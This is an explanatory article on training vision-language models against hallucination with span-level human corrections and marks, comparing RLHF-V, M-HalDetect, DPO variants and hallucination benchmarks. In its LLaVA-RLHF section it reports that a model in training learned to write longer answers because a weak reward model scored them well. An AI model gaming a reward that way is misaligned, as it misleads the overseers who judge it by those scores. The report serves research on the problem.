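# Correcting the wrong spans: segment-level human feedback against hallucination in vision-language models

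## Image-grounded errors, preference training and three kinds of feedback

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Segment-level feedback is a way of training them to make fewer false statements about the image. Annotators rewrite only the words in an answer that the image does not support, and the original and corrected answers form a training pair. A group at Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore introduced the method in 2023 as RLHF-V. Later projects have used other AI models to do the rewriting, or dropped the corrections and kept only the idea of giving some words more weight in training. It is harder to tell how much the corrections themselves contribute, because RLHF-V changed the training loss and other parts of the training method along with the data.

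### Vision-language models and their errors

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projector maps those vectors into the space where a language model represents words, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the vision encoder and the language model separately, then align the two on images with captions, then fine-tune the whole model on instructions about images.

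A hallucination is a statement in the response that the image does not support. Many hallucinations follow language patterns. A model that has just written "kitchen" is likely to write "sink", whether or not the image shows one. Yang and colleagues tested this by masking objects out of photographs, and models of several sizes and designs still reported the missing objects. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in four models using COCO, a large photo collection with labels for 80 classes of object. For these models, roughly half of the hallucinated objects in an average image came from the ten most frequent classes.

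Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red coat walking a dog past a bakery, with one bicycle against the wall and a cake in the window. A model writes:

> A woman in a red coat is walking her dog past a bakery. Two bicycles lean against the wall, and a cat sits in the window.

"Two" is a number error and "cat" is an object error. Calling the coat blue would have been an attribute error, putting the bicycle on the wrong side of the door would have been a position error, and saying the woman was carrying the dog would have been a relation error.

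Researchers define these categories differently. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) counts quantity as an attribute, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) treats number and location as basic facts about objects. Error counts by type are therefore rarely comparable across papers. Where a wrong span starts and ends is also a matter of convention. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset with token-level labels, marks only the noun when an object doesn't exist (e.g. "cat"), but both the attribute and the noun when an attribute is false (e.g. "blue coat").

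### Choosing, marking and rewriting

Comparing whole responses requires a second answer, such as "A woman in a blue coat walks a dog past a shop. A bicycle leans against the wall." This answer has one error where the first has two, but it also tells the reader less. An annotator instructed to minimise hallucinations picks it. That choice is recorded as a single bit, and the preferred answer describes the coat incorrectly while the rejected one had it right.

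In marking, the annotator highlights the errors in a single response, here "Two" and "cat", but doesn't correct them. M-HalDetect, a 2023 dataset, uses this kind of feedback.

In span correction, the annotator also rewrites the wrong spans, replacing "Two bicycles lean" with "One bicycle leans" and "cat" with "cake". This changes four of the 26 words. The correction shows where the errors are and what the text should say. It also provides a preference pair with no extra work, with the corrected text as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

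*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues for having annotators correct responses rather than choose between them. It splits the difference between a preferred and an inferior response into three parts: the behaviour people actually prefer, shallow features that happen to go with it (such as certain favourite words), and random variation in phrasing. Two independently written answers differ in all three ways, so a model trained on the comparison may learn the shallow features by mistake, and it needs more data to learn to ignore the phrasing. A corrected response keeps the original wording wherever it was true, which avoids most of the unwanted differences. The paper adds that annotators often disagree about which of two long, partly wrong answers is better, and that even a clear verdict doesn't show what the correct answer is.

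This is a good argument about what a label contains, but it leaves out annotation time. Finding and rewriting every error in a paragraph presumably takes longer than choosing the better response.

### Direct preference optimization

Most methods in this field train on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the method for text-only models. Here, $x$ denotes the image and prompt together, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

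The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Next comes the goal of training. The trained model $\pi$ should earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away, with distance measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This problem has an exact solution:

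$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best model scales each of the reference model's probabilities up or down according to reward. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice because it is a sum over every possible response.

Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the formula around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

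$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Apart from the last term, the reward is just $\beta$ times the log-ratio: the log-probability of the response under the trained model minus that under the reference model. The last term depends on $x$ alone, so it is the same for both responses and drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss for one pair, with $\rho(y)$ standing for the log-ratio of a response $y$:

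$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)] \big)$$

No separate reward model is necessary. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and lowers that of the rejected response by 1, the loss falls to about 0.31 with $\beta = 0.5$.

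$Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt about the same image, as they do with span corrections. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that some later methods break this condition by pairing one response with two different images.

A language model writes token by token, so the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens $y_i$, each conditional on the tokens before it:

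$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The log-ratio splits up in the same way. Every token has weight one in the sum, so "cat" counts no more than "the". In each update, one common factor multiplies the push on all the tokens. It is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and small when it ranks the pair correctly. The label also doesn't mark which words led to the preference, so training on the whole-response comparison above pushes up every word of the winner, including "blue", and pushes down every word of the loser, including "red".

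A model can still learn the distinction, because over thousands of pairs, true words should appear in the winning answers more often than false ones. In a text-only example, *From r to Q* (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO, then altered an answer so that it claimed a more senior job and a higher salary than it should have. The token-level rewards singled out the altered words. This was a qualitative demonstration on a chosen example, so it shows that DPO can assign credit to individual words, but not how reliably or from how little data. *Se-DPO* (2026) suggests that this assignment takes time to stabilize. During a DPO run, the ranking of tokens by reward size moved steadily closer to its final order, but the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end.

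Span correction narrows the comparison even under the ordinary DPO loss. The first sentence of the bakery description and everything before it are identical in the chosen and rejected responses, so the sentence's 13 words contribute equally to both log-ratios and cancel exactly. From "Two" and "One" onwards, the shared words no longer cancel completely because they follow slightly different text, but the corrected words are still the plainest difference between the responses. Dense DPO, the variant in RLHF-V, also gives the corrected tokens extra weight, so any benefit from the weighting is in addition to what the pairing already achieves.

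### LLaVA-RLHF and whole-response comparison

The standard example of whole-response comparison for vision-language models is LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun, Shen and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the older and more complex procedure that DPO was meant to simplify. Before applying it, the team further fine-tuned LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on human-annotated questions and captions.

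Sun and colleagues set aside 10,000 conversations about images and sampled new versions of the last answer from the model. Crowdworkers compared two answers and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they were equal on hallucinations. The comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. In one worked example for the crowdworkers, two answers describe a busy shopping street. One mentions parked vehicles that aren't there, and the other wrongly says a man is holding an umbrella. The instructions explain both mistakes and rate the second answer as better, but the training data includes only that preference and not the explanations.

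The comparisons were used to train a reward model, a copy of the vision-language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Its loss was the Bradley-Terry loss given above, with an explicit reward in place of the log-ratio. During reinforcement learning, the vision-language model answered about 72,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

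In early runs, the reward model was poor at spotting hallucinations, and the model being trained learned to give longer answers because they scored well. Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model extra facts, such as five human-written captions of the image, and by penalising length as well as wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

An ablation on MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test scored from 0 to 6, shows the effect of these additions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 before reinforcement learning, 1.8 after ordinary RLHF, and 2.1 after RLHF with the added facts and penalties. The human comparisons therefore did not raise the score until the captions and penalties were added. Even then, the share of answers with a hallucination barely changed, from 67% before reinforcement learning to 68% after. (For the 13-billion-parameter model it went from 55% to 57%.)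 The higher score must have come from more informative answers, or from a different mix of good and bad ones. LLaVA-RLHF is therefore an awkward baseline for whole-response comparison, since a paper that compares its own thousand-odd corrections with LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons is also comparing everything else in the two training methods.

### Measures of hallucination

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It checks the objects in a caption against the 80 COCO classes, using a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. An object is real if either the COCO labels or the human captions of the image include it. CHAIR yields two numbers:

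$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIRi is the mention-level rate and CHAIRs the response-level rate. The "s" stands for sentence, from a time when captions were one sentence long. The bakery description mentions four COCO objects: a person, a dog, a bicycle and a cat. One of them is false, so the description has a mention-level rate of 25% and counts as one hallucinated response. The second bicycle does not affect either rate, because CHAIR does not count how many of each object there are.

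Object HalBench applies CHAIR to long descriptions. In the version Yu and colleagues used, the model describes 300 COCO images in response to eight differently worded prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the objects from the text. This version's response-level rate excludes responses that mention no COCO object.

Both rates depend on how much a model writes. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" of each image instead of "a short caption", the average length rose from 64 to 91 words and the response-level rate almost doubled, from 32.7% to 62.7%. A model that writes only a short, correct caption such as "A woman is walking a dog" scores zero on both rates, the best possible result. Yang and colleagues note that a model can also improve its mention-level rate by repeating objects that are certainly in the image.

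*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) guards against this by also measuring coverage, the share of the objects in the image that a description mentions. If the labels for the bakery photograph listed ten objects and the description named seven of them, coverage would be 70%. The benchmark has 1,004 images with labels for all visible objects, including background ones such as floors. For descriptions, it reports a response-level rate (Hal), a mention-level rate averaged over responses (again under the name CHAIR), coverage (Cover), and a figure for false objects that annotators thought a model was likely to hallucinate (Cog).

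The results for two 2023 models show why these numbers need to be read together. GPT-4V covered more of the objects than Qwen-VL (67.1% against 49.4%), and a smaller share of its mentions were false (4.6% against 5.5%). Yet more of its descriptions contained a hallucination (30.7% against 23.6%), because it mentioned more and so had more chances to make at least one error per description. AMBER also has a separate set of yes/no questions, which extends to attributes and relations.

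MMHal-Bench, from the LLaVA-RLHF paper, consists of 96 questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and questions about things that are not in the picture. Sun and colleagues chose questions on which the original LLaVA hallucinated. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 without seeing the image, using a list of objects in it and a human-written answer. A grade of 3 or more counts as no hallucination. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 94% of the answers they checked, but warned that short or evasive answers can score well. Yu and colleagues did not trust GPT-4 to detect hallucinations from such incomplete descriptions, so they used its score to measure informativeness and had people determine the hallucination rate. An "MMHal-Bench hallucination rate" can therefore come from GPT-4 in one paper and from human judges in another.

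Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a more stable alternative to CHAIR. Instead of describing an image, the model answers questions such as "Is there a cat in the image?", half of which have the answer yes. The usual version uses 500 COCO images and has three splits of 3,000 questions each. In one split the absent objects are random, in another they are common in the dataset, and in the third they often appear alongside objects in the picture. The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall on the yes answers.

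POPE is now a weak benchmark. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled the images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% debatable, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 fell to tenth. In *SpecLook* (2026), 234 answers counted as errors under the original labels, but 137 of them were correct under the corrected labels and 41 were removed as ambiguous. Many models also get more than 90% of both kinds of question right, which leaves little room to show improvement. Evaluations also differ in how they extract the yes or no from a model's output, according to *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026). A more basic objection for span corrections is that a model's yes/no answers may be a poor guide to the long descriptions the corrections are supposed to fix.

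CHAIR, Object HalBench and POPE cover only object hallucinations, which may not be the largest problem. In *HALP* (2026), eight vision-language models hallucinated on average in 11.9% of cases involving attributes and 7.9% of those involving objects.

MHumanEval, which Yu and colleagues built for RLHF-V, uses human annotators to cover more types of error. They mark the hallucinated spans in each response and sort them into objects, positions, numbers and others. The score is the share of responses with at least one error, calculated for each type and overall. The benchmark has 146 items, 50 from Object HalBench and all 96 from MMHal-Bench. With so few items, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

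Papers usually report improvements on these measures as relative reductions, which can sound larger than the change in the rate. RLHF-V's headline 34.8% reduction in hallucination refers to object errors on MHumanEval, which fell from 33.6% of responses to 21.9% (from 49 to 32 of 146). That is a drop of 11.7 percentage points. The share of responses with any type of error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, which is a larger drop in points (19.2) but a smaller relative one (25.7%) because the starting rate was higher.

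## M-HalDetect: annotators mark errors without fixing them

M-HalDetect is a dataset of image descriptions in which people marked errors without correcting them. Gunjal, Yin and Bas, of the data-labelling company Scale AI, introduced it in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (August 2023), four months before RLHF-V. They used the labels to train a vision-language model directly and to train a separate model that scores descriptions. Both approaches reduced hallucination. Neither requires written corrections, so the results help show whether corrections are worth paying for.

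### The dataset

Gunjal and colleagues took 4,000 photographs from COCO and sampled four descriptions of each from InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model, for a total of 16,000. They set aside the descriptions of 800 images for testing. Ten annotators qualified by scoring at least 85% on example tasks, then labelled the text span by span.

Annotators labelled a span "accurate" if its objects, attributes and relations matched the image, and "inaccurate" if they didn't or if the span was an implausible interpretation. Plausible interpretations were labelled "analysis", and "unsure" was a last resort. For example, "It seems to be a relaxed morning in town" would be analysis if the model had added it to the bakery description. Annotators could skip a few words in sentences with many segments. Skipped words counted as accurate, so an overlooked error was recorded as accurate.

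Two authors independently labelled the descriptions of ten images and gave the same label to 83% of the words. Authors and annotators agreed 81% of the time. Some of these matches would occur by chance. People disagreed about whether a phrase was fact or interpretation, and about where an error ended. For a wrong colour, some marked only the adjective and others marked the whole phrase.

### The FDPO loss

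Fine-grained DPO (FDPO) treats every labelled span as a training example of its own. Let $y$ be the span and $x$ everything before it: the image, the prompt and the description so far. With $\rho$ again standing for the log-ratio, the loss for one span is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta\rho) & \text{if the span is accurate} \\ -\log \sigma(-\beta\rho) & \text{if the span is inaccurate} \end{cases} \qquad \rho = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

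The model can reduce the loss on "cat" only by making "cat" less probable at that point than it was under the reference model. This downward push weakens as the word becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Gunjal and colleagues used, it falls to about a quarter of its initial strength once "cat" is 55 times less likely. Accurate spans get an upward push that weakens as they become more probable. Neutral spans add nothing to the loss but remain part of the context for later spans. Because the spans don't overlap, one pass through the model yields the losses for a whole description.

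FDPO's loss resembles DPO's, but the derivation doesn't fully carry over. DPO compares two responses, so the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term cancels. FDPO scores each span on its own, so leaving the term out amounts to assuming that it is zero. FDPO also lowers the probability of "cat" without indicating what should replace it, whereas training on a corrected pair would raise the probability of "cake" at the same time.

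### Results on 50 images

To test the trained model, Gunjal and colleagues had people label descriptions of 50 new COCO images under the same instructions. The score is the share of words that are truthful, excluding analysis. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0, it always picks the most likely one.

| Method | Truthful share |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, temperature 0 | 0.71 |
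| FDPO, analysis ignored, temperature 0 | 0.83 |
| FDPO, analysis ignored, temperature 1 | 0.75 |
| FDPO, analysis penalised, temperature 0 | 0.70 |
| FDPO, analysis penalised, temperature 1 | 0.58 |
| Best of 16 samples | 0.82 |
| Best of 64 samples | 0.87 |
| Worst of 64 samples | 0.53 |

FDPO cut the false share from 0.29 to 0.17, which is the 41% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. The share is measured per word, so it isn't comparable with the response-level and mention-level rates in other papers.

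The last three rows come from rejection sampling, in which the model writes many descriptions and a reward model picks one. The reward model is a copy of InstructBLIP with a classifier in place of its output layer. At the end of each sentence, it estimates how likely the sentence is to be accurate, inaccurate or analysis. In its training data, a sentence was labeled inaccurate if it contained even one inaccurate or unsure span. The reward model classified 71% of the test sentences correctly, and a version with only two classes, inaccurate and everything else, reached 79%. A description's score is the log-probability that a sentence contains no hallucination, averaged over the description's sentences.

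Choosing the best of 64 descriptions gave the most truthful text, but took 64 times as much computation as generating one. The reward model also worked on descriptions from models whose output it wasn't trained on. Choosing the best of 16 raised the truthful share from 0.48 to 0.71 for mPLUG-Owl and from 0.81 to 0.83 for LLaVA. With a quarter of the training data, about 3,200 descriptions, the reward model was 73.8% accurate, compared with 74.9% with the full set.

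The variant of FDPO that also penalised analysis did no better than the untrained model at temperature 0, and the descriptions it wrote at temperature 1 were 42% false. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that length was the cause. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of interpretation. Making that sentence less likely also made stopping less likely, so the model kept writing after it had run out of true things to describe. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the loss, which penalised the closing sentence and included nothing to make the description end without it.

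The successful variant's descriptions became "slightly more generic than before", and perhaps less precise, which Gunjal and colleagues read as a hint of overfitting. They scored the share of correct words so that an unhelpful model wouldn't do well, but a very short, correct caption still gets a perfect score, as it does with CHAIR. They didn't measure how much of the image the descriptions covered, so some of the rise from 0.71 to 0.83 could come from safer descriptions rather than better reading of the image.

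### What a marked error can teach

Yu and colleagues object that this kind of feedback is incomplete. The annotator rejects "cat" but never supplies "cake", so in their view the model cannot learn the boundary between right and wrong. This is true of the marked span. FDPO does provide positive examples by raising the probability of every span labelled accurate, but those spans describe the coat and the dog rather than the cake.

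What happens at the marked span depends on the alternatives the model already considers likely. A language model gives each possible next token $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$. For any token other than "cat",

$$\frac{\partial \log p_{\text{cat}}}{\partial z_j} = -p_j$$

A training step that lowers the probability of "cat" therefore raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model's second guess gains the most. Suppose the model gave "cat" 50%, "cake" 30% and "plant" 20%. Removing "cat" and scaling up the rest leaves the correct word, "cake", at 60%. But if "cake" had started at 5% and "plant" at 45%, "plant" would end up at 90%, and the model would have replaced one hallucination with another. Training on a rewrite that contains "cake" raises the probability of "cake" in both cases.

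*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is optimistic about this mechanism. It cites an experiment in which penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, matched full reinforcement learning, and explains the result by probability moving to alternatives that were already fairly likely under the model. It argues more generally that errors can be listed, while good answers vary endlessly with context. The reverse seems true of image descriptions, because the bakery window contains one cake and a model could wrongly mention any number of other things.

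*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) provides better evidence that wrong answers carry information about right ones. One copy of a language model learned to produce incorrect answers to test questions, and its scores then served as a signal of what to avoid. On new questions, this copy gave incorrect answers a much higher probability than before and correct answers a lower one, although its fine-tuning had never included a correct answer. But the original model already gave correct answers fairly high probabilities. M-HalDetect hints at something similar for images. InstructBLIP's 64 samples ranged from 53% truthful at worst to 87% at best, so the model could often produce better wording, and the annotators' marks were enough to train a classifier that found it.

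The problem is harder when the second guess is also wrong. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) designed a loss that aims for the result in the example above, with the bad token at zero and all others scaled up equally. They warn that this loss could make similar bad words more common if nobody has flagged them. They also tested cruder penalties, which lower a token's probability without specifying where that probability should go. In a text summarisation test, applying these penalties to hallucinated tokens, with ordinary training on the other tokens, cut the hallucination rate from 21% to between 3% and 4%. (The same automatic detector supplied the labels and measured the result.) But one penalty raised the number of repeated words from 76 to 1,297, and another left stray question marks in 324 places.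 Without the training on the other tokens, the model wrote only disfluent text after a few steps.

The same thing happened in a vision-language model. *EFUF* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP, an image-text matching model, to find clauses with hallucinated objects, then trained MiniGPT-4 to make those clauses less likely and clauses with real objects more likely. Human judges found hallucinations in 39% of the model's responses, down from 69%, but many sentences were fragmentary or incoherent. Adding ordinary training on complete, mostly accurate responses restored fluency but raised the hallucination rate to 45%. EFUF's penalty has no lower limit, whereas FDPO's fades, which may be why Gunjal and colleagues reported generic descriptions rather than incoherent ones.

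Machine translation gives a cleaner measure of the penalty's own effect, because professional translators have marked error spans in tens of thousands of machine translations. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) added the parts of their training method one at a time and scored the results with MetricX, an automatic measure on which lower is better. For English to German, the starting model scored 4.20. Training on all of the marked translations lowered the score to 3.57, leaving out the error spans lowered it to 3.49, and penalising those spans lowered it to 3.33. Also ignoring all text after the first error lowered it to 2.94, the largest gain after the first. For Chinese to English, the last two steps made almost no difference.

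Most of the improvement came from correct text, and the penalty added a modest amount. The gain from dropping later text also suggests a weakness in FDPO, which can reward "sits in the window" as an accurate continuation of a sentence about a cat that isn't there. Training on marks still worked better than training on rankings. When the team turned the same annotations into preference pairs of whole translations and trained with DPO, the English-German score was only 3.79. On Chinese to English, DPO matched the span method on MetricX but was far behind on a second quality measure.

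None of these experiments compares marks with rewrites. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) did compare them, using English-to-German translations of TED talks. Ten people, mostly translation students, marked errors in about 1,040 sentences and corrected about as many others. The main measure was how much editing the model's output needed to match a reference translation, and both kinds of feedback lowered it from 58.6 to 57.4. Human raters judged 64% of the marking model's translations and 65% of the correcting model's to be at least as good as the original model's. Correcting took about five times as long as marking, and a model trained on a fifth of the corrections, to roughly equalize effort, reached only 57.9.

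This is the strongest evidence against Yu and colleagues' objection, but it has limits. Scoring against independent references may undervalue corrections, as Kreutzer and colleagues point out. Reducing each corrected sentence to a single quality score also worked as well as training on the corrections themselves, so showing the model the right words had no measurable benefit on these isolated sentences. It could help more with a long image description that contains two or three errors.

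Their annotators were also less consistent when marking errors than when correcting them. Agreement on how much of a sentence was wrong was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they edited too much when correcting. They left only 3 sentences untouched, compared with 273 when marking, and some of their edits changed translations that were already good. Such edits would bring back the differences in phrasing that RLHF-V's corrections are supposed to exclude.

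*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes up for the missing correction by having the model write new descriptions throughout training and scoring each clause separately. A clause with a hallucinated object gets a penalty, one that names a new real object gets a reward, and one with no checkable object gets a small penalty. If the model replaces "cat" with "plant", the next round can penalise "plant" too. The reward for real objects counters the drift towards generic text. On AMBER, the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%, but coverage rose from 64% to 73%. On a measure combining faithfulness and coverage, the untrained model scored 76.5 and the clause-level method raised this to 82.8, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives the whole response one score, lowered it to 69.9.

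This requires labels that can be used to check text that has not been written yet. Long and colleagues used a larger vision-language model, with manual spot checks, to record whether each of 160 kinds of object was present in each of 5,000 images. The labels cover only presence, so they could be used to penalise the cat in the bakery window but not the second bicycle.

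## RLHF-V: annotators rewrite the wrong spans

Unlike M-HalDetect's annotators, RLHF-V's rewrote the errors they found. Yu and colleagues released the method in December 2023 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. They collected corrections to only about 1,400 responses, and the resulting model made far fewer errors than the original. But a good part of the improvement came from fine-tuning the model on a separate dataset before using the corrections.

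### Collecting the corrections

The responses came from Muffin, an open vision-language model that several members of the same team had built earlier using a 13-billion-parameter language model. According to *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), the images and prompts came from UniMM-Chat, the conversation dataset used to train Muffin. Some prompts asked for a detailed description of the image, and others asked a question about it.

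The average response had 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected spans, or one correction every 24 words. That makes about 3,700 corrections in all. On the project's web page, Yu and colleagues break them down by type. Objects account for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%. Another 10.0% concern attributes and 5.3% concern actions, which leaves 6.8% for everything else.

Almost 60% of the corrections therefore concern errors that CHAIR and Object HalBench do not count, such as the second bicycle outside the bakery.

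Corrections also handle missed errors better than marks do. In M-HalDetect, an error that the annotator missed counted as accurate text, so FDPO rewarded it. In a correction pair, a missed error appears in both the chosen and the rejected response, so most of its effect cancels. The model doesn't learn to avoid the error, but it isn't rewarded for it either.

### What editing removes, and what it can add

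Yu and colleagues argue that editing removes two unwanted differences between responses: shallow features and noise in the phrasing. Noise averages out over enough pairs, but shallow features differ in the same direction every time. A model that sees more pairs therefore learns them more strongly, and may produce them instead of the behaviour people want.

Editing in place removes nearly all the noise, but the argument about shallow features is weaker. In a ranking dataset such as LLaVA-RLHF's, both responses come from the same model, and annotators may prefer either. In a correction pair, the rejected response is always raw model output and the chosen response is always an annotator's edit of it. If annotators tend to add a few words or favour phrases that Muffin seldom uses, those habits distinguish chosen from rejected responses about as reliably as factual accuracy does.

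In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well a reward model could identify the corrected response from the text alone. They used a later, larger release of the RLHF-V data, with 5,265 prompts for training, 400 for testing, and no images shared between the two sets. A reward model given both the image and the text picked the corrected response in 87.0% of test pairs. A copy trained and tested on text alone picked it in 85.5%.

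Length partly reveals which response was corrected, since the corrected response was longer in 67.8% of the training pairs. But when Li and colleagues balanced the test set so that length no longer predicted the answer, the text-only model lost only a little accuracy, so it must have been using other features of the wording.

Some of those features may be worth learning. If a model often describes people in the background who aren't there, a text-only reward model can learn to give lower scores to phrases about them. A model that avoids such phrases will hallucinate less, but it will also leave out people who really are in the background.

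Amirloo and colleagues at Apple compared RLHF-V with POVID, a dataset built the opposite way. GPT-4V planted errors in answers that were assumed to be correct, so the original text is the chosen response and the edited text is the rejected one. A reward model based on LLaVA 1.5 and trained on RLHF-V was right on 86% of held-out RLHF-V pairs but only 12% of POVID pairs, where guessing would have given 50%. One trained on POVID scored 99% on POVID and 24% on RLHF-V. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that both reward models had learned to tell original text from edited text. When they trained on the two datasets together, so that this distinction no longer predicted the chosen response, accuracy on RLHF-V fell from 86% to 76%.

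The effect is not inevitable. Li and colleagues ran the same transfer test with a stronger model, InternVL2-8B, and the reward model they trained on RLHF-V got 75% of POVID pairs right. That was still well below the 89.5% from training on VLFeedback, a large dataset of AI rankings.

Li and colleagues also measured how the shortcuts affected performance. They had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to choose one. The standard RLHF-V reward model raised the score from 3.26 to 3.55 on a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge sees the image, but lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9 on MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities. They then trained a second version, giving more weight to pairs on which a text-only model did badly, and it scored 3.61 on MMHal-Bench and 44.5 on MM-Vet. The corrections therefore contain information about hallucination, and a reward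 model can learn more of it when it relies less on wording.

These experiments concern reward models, which are trained only to tell the two responses apart. RLHF-V directly trains the model that describes the images, and neither team measured how far that model picks up the same shortcuts. The results do show that editing leaves plenty of shallow differences between the responses that a model can detect, so Yu and colleagues' claim holds much better for noise than for bias.

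### The training recipe

Before applying the corrections to Muffin, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a large dataset of questions about photographs with short answers from people. Muffin's earlier conversation data came largely from language models, so this step exposed it to answers from people who had looked at the image. It also taught the model to give the short answers that the VQAv2 test requires.

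RLHF-V also stopped cropping the training images. Developers often crop images at random to add variety, but a crop can cut out an object that the accompanying text still mentions. Training then rewards the model for describing something it can't see.

Yu and colleagues then trained on the corrections with the dense DPO loss, using $\beta = 0.5$ and 32 pairs in each update. They trained for seven epochs, or passes through the data, which is roughly 300 updates with about 1,400 pairs.

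This final stage took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs, a figure displayed prominently on the project's pages. That time excludes the earlier fine-tuning on VQAv2 and the annotators' work. A team that already has a suitable starting model and the corrections needs very little computing time for this stage.

### Results against Muffin

On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for RLHF-V, and the share of false object mentions fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. GPT-4V, then the leading commercial model, scored 13.6% and 7.3%. The gap between 12.2% and 13.6% is about four descriptions out of 300, so the two models performed about equally on this test.

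RLHF-V did very well on 80 classes of common object, but human judges on MHumanEval found at least one error in 55.5% of its responses, against 45.9% for GPT-4V. RLHF-V made position errors in fewer responses than GPT-4V (7.5% against 12.3%) and object errors in about as many (21.9% against 22.6%), but GPT-4V made number errors in fewer responses.

The project's web page and code repository advertise the 34.8% cut in object errors as a cut in hallucination generally. Both that figure and the 26% cut across all error types are measured against the original Muffin, so any effect of the VQAv2 fine-tuning is counted as an effect of the corrections.

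Yu and colleagues also tested the known tendency of models to mention objects typical of a scene, such as a person in a street, whether or not they are there. They listed the ten most common objects in each of four scenes (living room, kitchen, bathroom and street), then compared how often a model hallucinated those objects in images of that scene with how often it did so across the whole benchmark. The rate was higher in the matching scene by an average of 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA 1.5, 5.0 for GPT-4V and only 1.7 for RLHF-V. They conclude that corrections teach a model where reasonable generalisation ends.

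That conclusion depends on measuring the increase in percentage points. Averaged over the four scenes, a matching scene raised RLHF-V's hallucination rate from 3.9% to 5.6% and LLaVA 1.5's from 21.8% to 31.0%, both relative increases of a little over 40%. RLHF-V hallucinated these objects much less often everywhere, but its rate rose by about the same proportion. The comparison also leaves out Muffin, so it can't show how training changed the tendency to hallucinate objects that fit the scene.

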